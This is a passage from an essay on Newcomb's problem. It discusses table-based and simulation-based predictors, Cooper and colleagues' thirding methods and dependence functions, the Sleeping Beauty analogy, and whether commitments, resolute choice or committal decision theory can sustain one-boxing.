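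Another reader pointed out that people have a limited ability to think, so they can't base a decision on just any aspect of their experience. Aaronson replied with the more modest claim that the predictor only has to be powerful enough to predict how many boxes the chooser opens, and anything else about her or her surroundings that might affect that choice. It therefore creates a second instance of her, at least for the moment of choosing. Even this may require a lot, because, as a third reader noted, she might ask her friends for advice, and the predictor would then need to simulate them too.

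The modest claim allows the predictor to model only part of the chooser, as Soares's Omicron does. Such a model might reach the rule "take only the opaque box" by reasoning as she does, but it would make a poor partner in a pact. It lacks her debts and any memory of her children, so it has no reason of its own to want her to have the money. She could also tell that she wasn't the model by remembering her first school, unless the predictor had included that memory too.

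### Predicting from a table

Neal describes a predictor that forecasts from a table of how people in different categories choose, which requires neither a copy of you nor new technology. The categories can be made narrow by combining yes-or-no facts, such as whether someone was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall or has a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. Four such facts produce 16 categories, and twenty produce more than a million.

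One of Neal's examples divides a population of 1,000 into two categories. The first contains 800 people, of whom 40 would take one box, and the second contains 200 people, of whom 110 would. If the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each category, it correctly predicts 73% of the one-boxers and 89% of the two-boxers. Neal wants the accuracy to be the same for both groups, so the predictor instead forecasts one-boxing for everybody in the second category and for a random 13.9% of the first. It then correctly predicts 77% of each group. At that accuracy, the expected value under EDT is $770,000 for one-boxing and $231,000 for two-boxing, so EDT still recommends one-boxing and CDT two-boxing, although the predictor hasn't modelled anybody's thoughts.

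The predictor can't learn how each category chooses by asking people, because answers to hypothetical questions are unreliable. Neal's predictor instead tricks a sample of people into believing they face the real problem, if necessary by bribing others to vouch for the predictor's accuracy. Their position resembles that of a simulated copy, since they believe the forecast is complete but their choices help determine forecasts for others. But those others are strangers, and one choice in a large sample hardly changes a forecast. A selfish chooser who suspects she is in the trial still has no causal reason to leave the second box.

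A little evidence suggests that crude prediction works. Neal discusses an experiment in which the psychologists Shafir and Tversky told 40 people that a program from MIT had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. No such program existed, and 65% of participants took one box. The researchers later found a simple rule based on those earlier answers that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks this probably overstates how well the rule would do with new people, because the researchers chose it to fit the same 40.

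A table can produce a genuine Newcomb problem only if the chooser doesn't know enough about it to work out the prediction. Neal criticises a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She knows from her scoffing classmates that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out before she decides that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no evidence about the prediction.

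Suppose instead that she knows her category but has no idea how people in it choose. Her own choice is then evidence about what they do, and so about what the predictor forecast. If there are two equally common categories and the predictor is 70% accurate overall, Neal calculates that she should be 70% confident that it forecast her choice correctly, whichever choice she makes. If the categories contain 80% and 20% of the population, her confidence should be about 72% if she is in the larger one and 63% if she is in the smaller.

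Neal would take both boxes from any predictor of this kind. The chooser's act is evidence about people like her, but it doesn't affect the table. The predictor also contains no copy of her that thinks about the boxes, so she has no one to make a pact with.

### Near-perfect prediction

Neal thinks a predictor could achieve near-perfect accuracy only by simulating the chooser. She knows many things that no table is likely to include, for example that she has a headache or has just thought of an unusual argument for taking both boxes. The predictor would also have to simulate her surroundings, perhaps including any coin she tosses.

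This is a claim about how varied people are. In another of Neal's examples, nine-tenths of the population never take one box and the remaining tenth do so 40% of the time. A table could then correctly predict the choices of 94% of one-boxers and 94% of two-boxers. If people's choices depended even more strictly on a few hidden traits, a table could be almost perfect. Neal is probably right that people who think hard about the boxes are less predictable than that, but this is a guess about human psychology.

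His verdict on the near-perfect predictor also assumes *functionalism*, the view that whether something has a mind depends on how it works, not what it is made of. On this view, a detailed enough simulation of the chooser is conscious, so she might be the copy and should take one box.

If functionalism is false, the simulation may have no experiences, in which case a chooser who notices that she is thinking can conclude that she is real. But if she then takes both boxes, she will find the opaque box empty, because the simulation will have gone through the same steps and produced the same output, "both boxes". A two-boxer can accept this, as she does in the ordinary problem. But a simulation without experiences would have no interests for a pact to serve.

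Neal admits that simulating a human chooser in enough detail may be beyond any possible technology. A chooser that was a program on a digital computer would be much easier to predict, since anyone with the program and its inputs could run it again exactly. Neal excludes such choosers from the standard problem, which he takes to be about human beings.

His two verdicts depend on the predictor's method, and its accuracy matters only as evidence of that method. Suppose the chooser wants the real chooser to be rich, and thinks there is a 0.2% chance that the predictor runs a single copy of her and a 99.8% chance that it uses a table. If she thinks she is equally likely to be the copy or the original in the first case, her overall probability of being a copy is 0.1%, just above the 1 in 1,001 at which CDT starts to recommend taking one box. She could safely take both boxes if the predictor used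 today's technology, but she would find it hard to rule out simulation that firmly if the predictor were a mysterious alien.

### A predictor that runs a copy half the time

A predictor can also run copies and still be fairly inaccurate. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a coin. After tails it simulates the chooser and is always right, and after heads it guesses and is right half the time, so it is 75% accurate overall. One-boxing is then worth $750,000 on average and two-boxing $251,000, a difference of $499,000.

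Cooper and colleagues point out that the disagreement over whether she should be 1/4 or 1/3 confident that she is the copy has the same structure as the *Sleeping Beauty problem*, which Elga discussed in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, using a drug to make her forget the first waking. The problem is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

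"Halfers" answer one half, because she knew she would wake either way and has learned nothing new. "Thirders" answer one third, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of the wakings would follow heads.

In the Newcomb version, the halfer is 1/4 confident that she is the copy and the thirder is 1/3 confident. If they both want the real chooser to be rich, their causal margins for one-boxing are

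thirder: 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

halfer: 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250

On average there are 1.5 choosers, one after heads and two after tails. Multiplying each margin by 1.5 shows which one matches the difference in average winnings.

| | Thirder | Halfer |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in being the copy | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Causal margin for one-boxing | $332,667 | $249,250 |
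| Margin × 1.5 choosers | $499,000 | $373,875 |

The thirder's margin is always the *ex ante* margin, meaning the one calculated before the problem begins, divided by the expected number of choosers. Before the coin lands, the expected number of copies is 0.5 and the number of real choosers is 1, so a rule of one-boxing gains 0.5 × $1,000,000 and gives up 1 × $1,000. The thirder gets her probabilities by dividing 0.5 and 1 by their total, 1.5. The halfer's probabilities are in a different ratio, so no single multiplier converts the *ex ante* margin into the halfer's for every sum in the boxes.

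With $400,000 in the transparent box, the halfer takes both boxes, although always one-boxing would earn $750,000 on average and always two-boxing only $650,000. The halfer makes this mistake whenever the transparent box holds between about $333,333 and $500,000.

The halfer's advice can also depend on details that don't affect what either rule earns. Imagine a predictor that always runs a copy but does the opposite of what the copy's choice calls for a quarter of the time. It is 75% accurate too. There are now always two choosers, so halfers and thirders agree on even odds. The copy's one-boxing raises the chance of a full box from 25% to 75%, and with $400,000 in the transparent box the margin is

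1/2 × $500,000 − 1/2 × $400,000 = $50,000

The halfer now takes one box, while the thirder takes one box from either predictor. Thirding therefore fits better with CDT, but this doesn't prove that thirders are right about probability. A halfer could keep her probabilities and give up CDT instead.

### When a link can pass for simulation

Cooper and colleagues ask whether this method is general, that is, whether a predictor made of simulations could reproduce any given link between the chooser's policy and what the predictor does. They describe the link with a *dependence function*. In Newcomb's problem, *F*(*p*) is the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box if the chooser takes one box with probability *p*. A perfect simulator has *F*(*p*) = *p*, and a 75% accurate predictor has *F*(*p*) = 1/4 + *p*/2.

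They aim to find beliefs under which CDT permits the *ex ante optimal policy*, the rule that gives a chooser who follows it the highest expected payoff, as judged before the problem begins. CDT permits a policy if a chooser who expects to follow it has no causal reason to do anything else.

Suppose first that the predictor runs *N* copies that choose independently, and fills the box with probability *c*ₖ when exactly *k* of them take one box. Then

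*F*(*p*) = Σ *c*ₖ × C(*N*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs from *k* = 0 to *N* and C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* copies out of *N*. Cooper and colleagues prove that an exact simulation model exists only for functions like this, which are polynomials in *p* and 1 − *p* with no negative coefficients. With two acts, that means any polynomial that stays strictly between 0 and 1 whenever *p* does, plus the constants 0 and 1.

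*F*(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*) fails this test. Under this rule, the predictor always fills the box for someone who decides by a fair coin and never fills it for someone who is certain what she will do. To get *F*(0) = 0, a predictor that uses *N* copies must leave the box empty whenever all of them take both boxes. But *N* coin-tossing copies all take both boxes with probability 1/2ᴺ, so a coin-tosser would sometimes find the box empty, which contradicts *F*(1/2) = 1.

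Cooper and colleagues show that simulations can approximate any continuous dependence function as closely as one likes. The predictor runs *N* copies, calculates the fraction that took one box, and applies *F* to that fraction instead of to *p*. As *N* grows, the result approaches *F*(*p*) for every *p*, and some sequence of policies that CDT permits in these approximate problems approaches the ex ante optimal policies of the original. This result is weaker than it sounds, because many bad policies are also limits of permitted policies if the series of approximations is chosen carefully, although the optimal policies can be reached with every such series.

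Their most general method, *Generalised Generalised Thirding*, applies whenever *F* is differentiable, and it doesn't need a simulation model. Suppose the chooser moves a small fraction *ε* of her probability onto an act *a*. The method describes the resulting change in *F* as

change in *F* ≈ *ε* × *ρ* × (*τ*(*a*) − *F*)

where *ρ* is a weight of at least zero and *τ*(*a*) is a probability. Her confidence that she is the predictor is then proportional to *ρ* times the expected number of predictions it makes. If she is the predictor, she assumes that by choosing *a* she fills the box with probability *τ*(*a*).

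The 75% predictor fits with *ρ* = 1, *τ* = 3/4 for one-boxing and *τ* = 1/4 for two-boxing. The chooser also has weight 1 as herself, so she gives even odds to being the predictor. Her margin for one-boxing is

1/2 × (3/4 − 1/4) × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $249,500

and multiplying by the total weight of 2 gives $499,000 again.

### Permitted policies that are not the best

With any differentiable dependence function, the ex ante optimal policy is always among those that CDT and Generalised Generalised Thirding permit, but it needn't be the only one. Cooper and colleagues prove that a policy *π* is permitted exactly when

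∂E[*u* | *π*] / ∂*π*(*a*) ≤ 0 for every act *a*

Here E[*u* | *π*] is the ex ante expected payoff, and the derivative is the rate at which it rises as the chooser shifts towards *a*. So a policy is permitted if no small shift away from it raises the expected payoff to first order. For the 75% predictor, the expected payoff is $251,000 + $499,000 × *p*, which rises until *p* = 1, so only one-boxing is permitted. In some other problems the expected payoff has several local maxima, and the condition can also hold at a local minimum.

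Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between Dorothea and her twin Theodora. Theodora takes a drug that prevents new memories and has to choose twice, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 2 units if she defects, plus 3 if Theodora counts as cooperating. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora does so on each occasion with probability

*F*(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³

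Dorothea can treat this as simulation. On each occasion, Theodora runs three copies of her and follows the majority with probability 5/6, otherwise doing the opposite. That makes six copies and one real Dorothea, so she is 6/7 confident that she is a copy.

CDT then permits Dorothea to cooperate with a probability of 0, about 0.36 or about 0.88. Cooperating with probability 0.88 is ex ante optimal and earns about 2.19 units on average, while always defecting earns about 2.08. Cooperating with probability 0.36 earns about 1.68, the worst result of any policy, but if she expected to follow it, she would have no causal reason to change. An agreement could help her and her simulated copies settle on 0.88, and once they expected one another to keep it, none of them would gain by breaking it.

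### Poisoned wine and linked coins

When the dependence function jumps, the method can fail completely. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, a demon gives the chooser a bottle of wine, which it has poisoned if it predicted any chance that she would drink. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to her, drinking poisoned wine −100, and not drinking 0. Here *F*(*p*) is the probability of poison when she drinks with probability *p*, so it is 0 when *p* = 0 and 1 for any larger *p*. The only optimal policy is never to drink.

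Suppose she expects to follow that policy. If she is the demon's prediction, her choice makes no difference, since the real chooser won't drink the wine. If she is the real chooser, the wine is safe and she would enjoy it. So any confidence that she is the real chooser gives her a causal reason to drink.

Changing her beliefs about who she is can't solve this unless those beliefs become unreasonable. Cooper and colleagues require the beliefs to be "faithful", meaning that if an exact copy of her might exist, she must give some probability to being that copy and think that its choice follows hers. The beliefs also must not be "fanciful", so she must give no probability to a position that can't occur if she follows her policy. CDT doesn't permit abstinence under any beliefs that meet both conditions.

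The results also require copies to randomise independently. Suppose the chooser can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, and the predictor has put $3 in whichever box her copy didn't take. If the copy took neither, the predictor put the $3 in one of them at random. Independent coin tosses would earn her 50 cents on average. If her coin always lands the same way as the copy's, however, she always picks the empty box, and her best policy is to take neither. But if she expects to take neither and might be real, paying $1 for an even chance of $3 looks like a good bet. Her copy reasons the same way and takes the same box, so she loses a dollar. The two could avoid this by agreeing to take neither box, but each would have a causal reason to break the agreement.

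### Identifying with a table

Generalised Generalised Thirding applies to Neal's 77% table as easily as to a simulator. If the table is 77% accurate whatever the chooser does, the method lets her give even odds to being the table, and her causal margin for one-boxing is $269,500. Neal would have her take both boxes because she knows the table isn't running her thoughts.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even when the predictor doesn't simulate anyone, because perhaps identification should depend only on how a thing behaves or functions. She could then treat a prediction that always matches her act as an exact copy of herself. This is plausible for a model that reasons as she does, but much less so for a table that lists her height and brain size, and that in any case matches her act only 77% of the time.

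They also openly look for beliefs that justify good policies. They require those beliefs to be independent of the payoffs, so the chooser can't adopt a belief just because it would make her richer. But their framework leaves open how the dependence between choice and prediction arises. Suppose Nozick's would-be scholar treats his choice of career as evidence about whether his father carried the gene. Under the same equations, he could give some probability to being whatever settled who his father was. A two-boxer would say that he should reject that belief rather than choose baseball because of it. A chooser with good evidence that the predictor uses only a table has the same reason to reject the belief that she might be the table, and even if she accepted it, the table couldn't agree to a pact.

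## Whether a commitment made beforehand can hold

An agreement reached in front of the boxes gives a two-boxer no reason to leave the $1,000, because the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. An earlier commitment might do better. Suppose that, a week before the predictor examines her, the chooser signs a contract to pay a friend $5,000 if she takes both boxes. Taking the second box would then gain her $1,000 but cost her $5,000. Her copy remembers signing the contract. The copy will never have to pay, but it doesn't know it is a simulation, so it takes only the opaque box, and the predictor fills that box.

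### Before or after the examination

CDT favours this contract because signing it helps to cause the forecast. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, someone who has bound herself to one box expects $990,000, while someone who will take both expects $11,000. Before the examination, a causal decision theorist should therefore pay up to $979,000 to bind herself. After the examination, she should pay up to $1,000 to avoid being bound, because it can no longer affect what is in the opaque box and would only stop her from taking the $1,000 in the other one.

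She may not know whether the examination has happened yet. If *t* is her probability that it hasn't, binding herself is worthwhile when

*t* × $979,000 > (1 − *t*) × $1,000

which is true whenever *t* is above 1/980. Anyone who seriously expects to face the boxes one day therefore has a causal reason to commit herself now, even if she thinks the predictor has very probably examined her already.

The commitment doesn't need to be perfectly reliable. If the real chooser and her copy each keep it nine times in ten, independently of each other, the real chooser still wins $900,100 on average.

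A commitment made before the examination is not an agreement between two parties, because only one person exists then. The predictor copies her commitment along with the rest of her. Once the copy exists, each can bind only herself, and the real chooser's commitment comes too late to affect the forecast. So by the standards of CDT, the real chooser can usefully bind herself only before there is a copy to make a pact with.

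Some predictors make their forecast before the agent can commit to anything. Cooper and colleagues mention one that bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. Nothing she signs during her life can affect that forecast, so CDT recommends two-boxing from any point of view after she is born. CDT would favour a one-boxer's genes if she could choose her own genes beforehand, but nobody has ever been able to make that choice.

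This is why Cooper and colleagues define the ex ante optimal policy in terms of EDT, which favours one-boxing however early the prediction was made. They note that a causal definition would give the same results from a point of view early enough that every link between the agent and her surroundings would be causal. So with the DNA predictor, the agent would have wanted to adopt the rule beforehand but could never have done so in time.

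### An agent that rewrites itself

An agent that could edit its own decision procedure wouldn't need a contract. Suppose such an agent follows CDT, is sure it isn't a simulation, and learns about Newcomb's problem at noon. It would rewrite itself to take one box from any predictor that examines it after noon, because it can see that those predictors will reward one-boxers.

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and can rewrite itself at noon has a causal reason to commit to one-boxing for predictors who examine it afterwards, but not for those who examined it that morning. One-boxing for the morning predictors would cost it $1,000 each time and couldn't cause any of them to fill the opaque box. The rewritten agent, which some writers call "Son-of-CDT", therefore takes one box if the predictor examined it at 12:01 p.m. and both boxes if the predictor examined it at 11:59 a.m.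 A morning predictor that foresaw both the rewriting and the eventual choice would leave the opaque box empty.

Critics find this pattern absurd, because the boxes, the agent and the predictor's skill are the same in both cases. A causal decision theorist can answer that the two minutes determine whether the agent can still influence the forecast, which is the only difference she thinks matters. Either way, she can't claim that the power to change its mind permanently is enough to fix a CDT agent's problem in Newcomb's case, because the fix works only for later predictions.

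### Plans that are worth adopting

Contracts and rewriting work by removing the later temptation or the power to give in to it. Some philosophers think a rational person can keep to a plan without either.

David Gauthier developed the best-known version in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. He contrasted a straightforward maximiser, who always does whatever she expects to benefit her most, with a *constrained maximiser*, who keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to do the same. People can often tell the two apart, so the constrained maximiser gets offers that the straightforward one doesn't. Her disposition benefits her, and Gauthier inferred that it is rational to act on it even when she would gain more by breaking a particular agreement.

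MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, describes situations in which someone does best by intending an act but not by performing it. Gauthier argued that in such situations the intention is rational because having it benefits the person, and that if the intention is rational, so is the act. According to MacIntosh (2022), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, Gauthier's underlying view was that the correct theory of rationality is the one that would best serve the aim of rationality if we obeyed it. For followers of David Hume, that aim is to satisfy one's desires.

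This appeals to one-boxers because Newcomb's predictor is an extreme case of someone who can tell what kind of person you are. Gauthier wrote about the predictor in a 1989 paper, "In the Neighbourhood of the Newcomb-Predictor", which Cooper and colleagues cite as a source for the idea of judging an act by what the agent would have wanted to commit to earlier.

*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a LessWrong post, attributes to Gauthier the view that we should ask which decision theory leads to the greatest payoff, and presents some counterarguments by Derek Parfit. In one of Parfit's best-known examples, a robber threatens a man's family to make him open his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but that doesn't make what he does under its influence rational. A two-boxer can likewise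 argue that although it may be rational to become someone who keeps the pact, that doesn't make keeping it rational.

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier revised his earlier argument. He now argued that it is rational to keep an assurance if giving and keeping it leaves you better off than never having given it. This doesn't justify carrying out a threat that failed to deter anyone, since the person who made it would have been better off saying nothing.

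The result of the test depends on when the pact is made. Someone who commits herself before the examination and then takes one box can expect $990,000, far more than if she had never committed herself. Someone who first accepts the pact in front of the boxes is too late to affect what they contain. If the test compares what each course would cause, keeping the pact leaves her $1,000 worse off than never accepting it. So even if Gauthier is right that people should keep worthwhile assurances, a causal decision theorist can deny that the late pact is worthwhile.

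### Resolute choice and the toxin

Edward McClennen reached a similar conclusion in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will do later and plans around it. If she expects to take the thousand, she might pay $20,000 for a lock on the transparent box. A *resolute* chooser decides on the best plan and then follows it because it was her plan. She gets the same million without spending the $20,000. McClennen counts this saving in favour of resolution, since the resolute chooser does better by her own standards and doesn't have to restrain her later self.

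If she can keep a resolution, she saves the cost of a lock. But the sophisticated chooser buys one because she doubts that she can, and knowing how much she would save doesn't make her better at keeping the resolution.

Kavka's toxin puzzle shows how being forced to do something differs from resolving to do it. In the puzzle, a billionaire pays you if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow. McClennen pointed out that a device that forced you to drink would ensure that you drank, but not that you intended to at midnight, so the billionaire might owe you nothing. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, it doesn't matter whether a lock, a contract or strength of character keeps you from taking the second box.

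If Gauthier's 1994 test is right, it solves the toxin puzzle easily. A million dollars and a day of illness is better than neither, so drinking the toxin is part of a worthwhile plan. You will therefore have a reason to drink it tomorrow, and nothing prevents you from intending tonight to drink it. But this depends on the disputed claim that the value of the whole plan is still a reason to act when only its unpleasant part is left.

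### Satan's apple

A defender of CDT might accept that its followers would do better if they could bind themselves, but deny that the theory is to blame when they can't. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued for this in 2004. Meacham describes one of their examples in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009). Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first being half the apple, the second a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, and has offered them all within two minutes. The value of each piece to her is the fraction of the apple it makes up, but if she accepts infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden of Eden, which is worth −10.

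Eve thinks that taking one piece won't affect what she does about the others. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, refusing this one won't save her, and if she isn't, taking it does no harm. So she should take it, and the same reasoning applies to every piece. She ends up with the whole apple but loses the Garden, for a total of 1 − 10 = −9, when refusing every piece would have given her 0.

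If Eve could bind herself at the start, she would commit to some large finite number of pieces. Merely planning to stop at a million wouldn't help, because she would then have the same reason as before to take the next one. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that she isn't irrational and that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". The later paper *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* examines binding as a solution and likewise finds that people in such cases can be led into losses although their preferences have no obvious defect.

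To make the verdict easier to accept, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne replace Eve with an endless series of advisers. Each sits in a separate cubicle, decides about one piece and cares only about Eve. No adviser can influence the others, so each should recommend taking the piece. The real chooser and a copy are in a similar position if both want the chooser to be rich. If the advisers are alike, one adviser's refusal would be evidence that the others refuse too. A follower of EDT would count that as a reason to refuse, but the three philosophers are causal decision theorists and don't.

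The power to bind herself would save Eve, because everything she needs to control is still in the future when Satan makes his first offer. But a chooser who got the same power in front of the boxes would have no causal use for it, because their contents are already fixed.

### Meacham's objection and his alternative

Meacham turns the defence into a general rule, which he calls the Binding Principle. Under this rule, a theory's counterintuitive results don't count against it if they arise only for people who can't bind themselves. He then shows that the rule would hurt CDT in the argument over why two-boxers aren't rich.

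Causal decision theorists often answer that argument with cases where followers of EDT end up poorer. Meacham discusses one from Arntzenius in which the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it.

A follower of CDT ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees every time, and can expect nine wins and one loss, for a gain of $7. A follower of EDT bets on the Red Sox every time, because she prefers to win $2 if she hears that she will win, and to lose $1 if she hears that she will lose. She can expect to lose $7. If she could bind herself, though, she would commit to the Yankees before the predictor told her anything.

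Under the Binding Principle, the baseball case doesn't count against EDT, but Newcomb's problem still counts against CDT, because binding wouldn't help a two-boxer if the predictor forecast her choice before she was born. A causal decision theorist who blames bad luck for Eve's expulsion therefore has to give up a good reply to one-boxers.

Meacham thinks everyone should reject the principle, because a problem in which people can bind themselves is a different problem, with extra options. Saying that Eve would have been all right if she could have bound herself is like saying that she would have been all right in a different situation. He accepts that a theory shouldn't be blamed for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding, but other theories can avoid Eve's bad result without it.

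His own example is *committal decision theory*. It ranks whole strategies, each of which specifies an act for every decision problem the agent might face. The value of a strategy *S* is

CoEU(*S*) = Σ *ic*(*w*ᵢ : *S*) × *iu*(*w*ᵢ)

The sum runs over all the ways the world might be, *w*ᵢ. The term *iu*(*w*ᵢ) is how much the agent initially valued each one, and *ic*(*w*ᵢ : *S*) is the probability she initially gave it on the supposition that she would follow *S*. The theory has evidential and causal versions, depending on how one understands that supposition. The agent finds the best strategy and does what it specifies for the problem she faces.

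She does what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. She needn't have made a plan or foreseen the problem, and the theory doesn't rely on willpower. Meacham notes that the proposals of Gauthier and McClennen, by contrast, require an actual earlier commitment. The theory also makes a pact unnecessary. On the evidential version, the real chooser leaves the thousand because one-boxing is part of the best strategy, whether or not she has agreed anything with her copy. The causal version is less helpful, since it would presumably still recommend taking both boxes if the prediction was made before she had any beliefs.

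An objector might ask why she should be guided by her initial probabilities rather than her current ones. Meacham replies that if the objector means she should maximise expected utility by her current probabilities, the objection assumes that standard decision theory is right. He also points out that a strategy can respond to what she has learned, because the act it specifies depends on her current beliefs.

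A more serious difficulty is that committal decision theory evaluates strategies as if the agent were sure to follow them. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects that she would start drinking if she went. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go, which Meacham accepts is counterintuitive. An agent with unreliable self-control needs a rule that accounts for her likely lapses, and the value of a pact also depends on whether the parties would keep it.

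### The earlier self and the later self

Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham all try to preserve some version of *dynamic consistency*, the requirement that a rational person's later choices carry out the plan that looked best earlier. Anthony DiGiovanni rejects this requirement in a blog post, relying on Brian Hedden's idea of *time-slice rationality*, which treats "you" at different times as different decision-makers. On this view, your later self should do what is best by her own values and evidence, and she is no more bound by your earlier plans than by somebody else's.

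DiGiovanni agrees that an earlier self who really can bind the later one should do so when doing so is beneficial. But he denies that intending to one-box binds the later self. In his view, the intention doesn't oblige your later self to carry it out, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

An obvious objection is that people often get their future selves to do things they won't feel like doing. Someone who resolves in the morning to go to the gym may well go in the evening. DiGiovanni replies that the evening self has her own reasons to go. She has already made some effort and likes the thought of getting fit, so going home has become less appealing. Similarly, someone who has promised to keep a friend's secret will usually feel guilty if she tells it. DiGiovanni finds it hard to imagine that psyching himself up to one-box would make him feel worse about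 taking both boxes once he saw them open.

Both boxes are transparent in his version of Newcomb's problem, so his later self knows exactly what is in them and has different evidence from the self who made the plan. He accepts that in ordinary cases nothing relevant changes between the intention and the act, so whether to stick to the intention is hardly a question.

With an opaque box, the later self has learned nothing new about the money, so DiGiovanni's argument applies less directly. Time-slice rationality is compatible with both EDT and CDT, but under either theory it implies that her earlier resolution doesn't by itself give her a reason to keep it.

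DiGiovanni also answers the argument that a resolution is less trouble than a device that forces you to keep it. In a story of Parfit's, a driver will take a hitchhiker stranded in the desert to the city only if the driver foresees that he will pay on arrival. Joe Carlsmith remarked that he would gladly set up a bomb to blow off his arm if he failed to pay. The argument is that he could skip the bomb and just pay. In reply, DiGiovanni imagines that your mother, who cares about your survival as much as you do, meets you in the city, and the driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it, because you are already safe. DiGiovanni holds that your later self is in the same position.

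This comparison is persuasive only if the later self is as separate from the earlier one as a mother is from her child. McClennen's resolute chooser would say that she made the plan herself. But even she has to show that she would follow it, and DiGiovanni worries that people overestimate how reliably they would follow such plans. They may give up the thousand because of a commitment that never bound them and so never earned them anything.

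He doesn't object to real changes of mind. He thinks it might be reasonable to convince yourself, before the predictor looks, that one-boxing is rational. A simulation that runs until the copy chooses would test whether you had succeeded.

### One long decision

In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) deny that the commitment and the choice are separate events. They think that a rational person's beliefs, desires and decisions cohere over time, so her choice results from a process that had already started when the predictor interviewed her. The predictor detects signs of where that process is heading. Her psychological make-up is therefore a common cause of the prediction and the choice.

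Viger and colleagues compare this to a golf swing. Golfers need a good follow-through, even though the ball has already left the club by then, because a swing that isn't going to end properly won't strike the ball properly either. A golfer with a strained shoulder might reason that the follow-through can't affect the ball and only risks further injury. If she decides to stop her swing just after impact, she keeps hitting bad shots. Viger and colleagues think a two-boxer makes the same mistake.

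Viger and colleagues expect players to waver. A player might convince herself that she will take one box, then reason that the predictor must have been convinced too, so she can safely take both. But they say that the predictor will also have seen signs of this reasoning, or of any other last-minute change of heart, and the opaque box will be empty.

This partly answers Neal, who objects to their view, and to Spohn's, on the grounds that people can reconsider. But Viger and colleagues also claim that a committed one-boxer who switched at the last instant would be acting against her own psychological history, and so irrationally. Neal's objection is stronger against this claim, because someone who thinks of a better argument while looking at the boxes and changes her mind because of it seems perfectly rational.

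The golf analogy has a similar weakness. The injured golfer hits badly because her intention to stop early spoils her swing before she reaches the ball. If she had intended a full swing and felt a sudden pain after impact, stopping then would not affect the shot. Likewise, anyone who plans to betray the pact has a causal reason to drop the plan before the predictor examines her, but if she is first tempted after the examination, betraying the pact can no longer change the prediction.

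Viger and colleagues admit that the history matters. They say that if a player fell ill and sent a friend whom the predictor had never examined, the friend should take both boxes. A two-boxer will reply that the friend and the player would face the same boxes with the same money in them.

They also suggest that few two-boxers would take the thousand if lifting its lid had a 99% chance of opening a trap door and losing the million. That is surely true, but lifting the lid would then cause the loss, and two-boxers say there is no such causal link in the original problem.

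The more time passes between the forecast and the choice, the less natural it is to speak of a single decision. Viger and colleagues extend their view to predictions made in the remote past, though they admit that the player's own thinking is then only the last small part of the causal chain. At the other extreme, Neal mentions Peter Slezak's proposal that a predictor could use brain signals that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. The player would then already be making the decision when the predictor acted, but Neal calls so short an interval ridiculous for Newcomb's problem because it leaves the player no time to reconsider.

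## Whether the pact survives learning which party you are

A self-interested chooser gains from the pact only because she might be either party. If she wants the real chooser to be rich, the same uncertainty gives her a causal reason to take one box. Suppose that just before choosing, she notices a blue stamp on her hand. She knows that the predictor never stamps simulated hands, so she learns that she is the real chooser.

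### A mark that no simulation carries

Under CDT, the stamp removes her reason to take one box. The chance that she is the copy falls to zero, so the advantage of one-boxing is

0 × $1,000,000 − 1 × $1,000 = −$1,000

If her copy cared about her winnings, it took one box, so taking both now gets her $1,001,000. But a predictor that left stamps out of its simulations would soon have a poor record with people who reason this way, just as it would if its copies knew they were copies. A predictor with a good record probably stamps its copies too, in which case she can't tell from the stamp whether she is a copy.

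EDT's advice depends on whether her choice is still evidence about the copy's. Cooper and colleagues distinguish an exact copy, which has all the same observations as the agent, from a decision-theoretic copy, which only acts as the agent does in all relevant situations. The stamped chooser has no exact copy, but she may still have a decision-theoretic one. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the copy took one box if she takes one box after seeing the stamp, and *q*₂ the probability that it did so if she takes both. EDT recommends one box when

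(*q*₁ − *q*₂) × $1,000,000 > $1,000

so a difference of more than a tenth of a percentage point is enough. With *q*₁ at 95% and *q*₂ at 94%, one-boxing is worth $950,000 and two-boxing $941,000.

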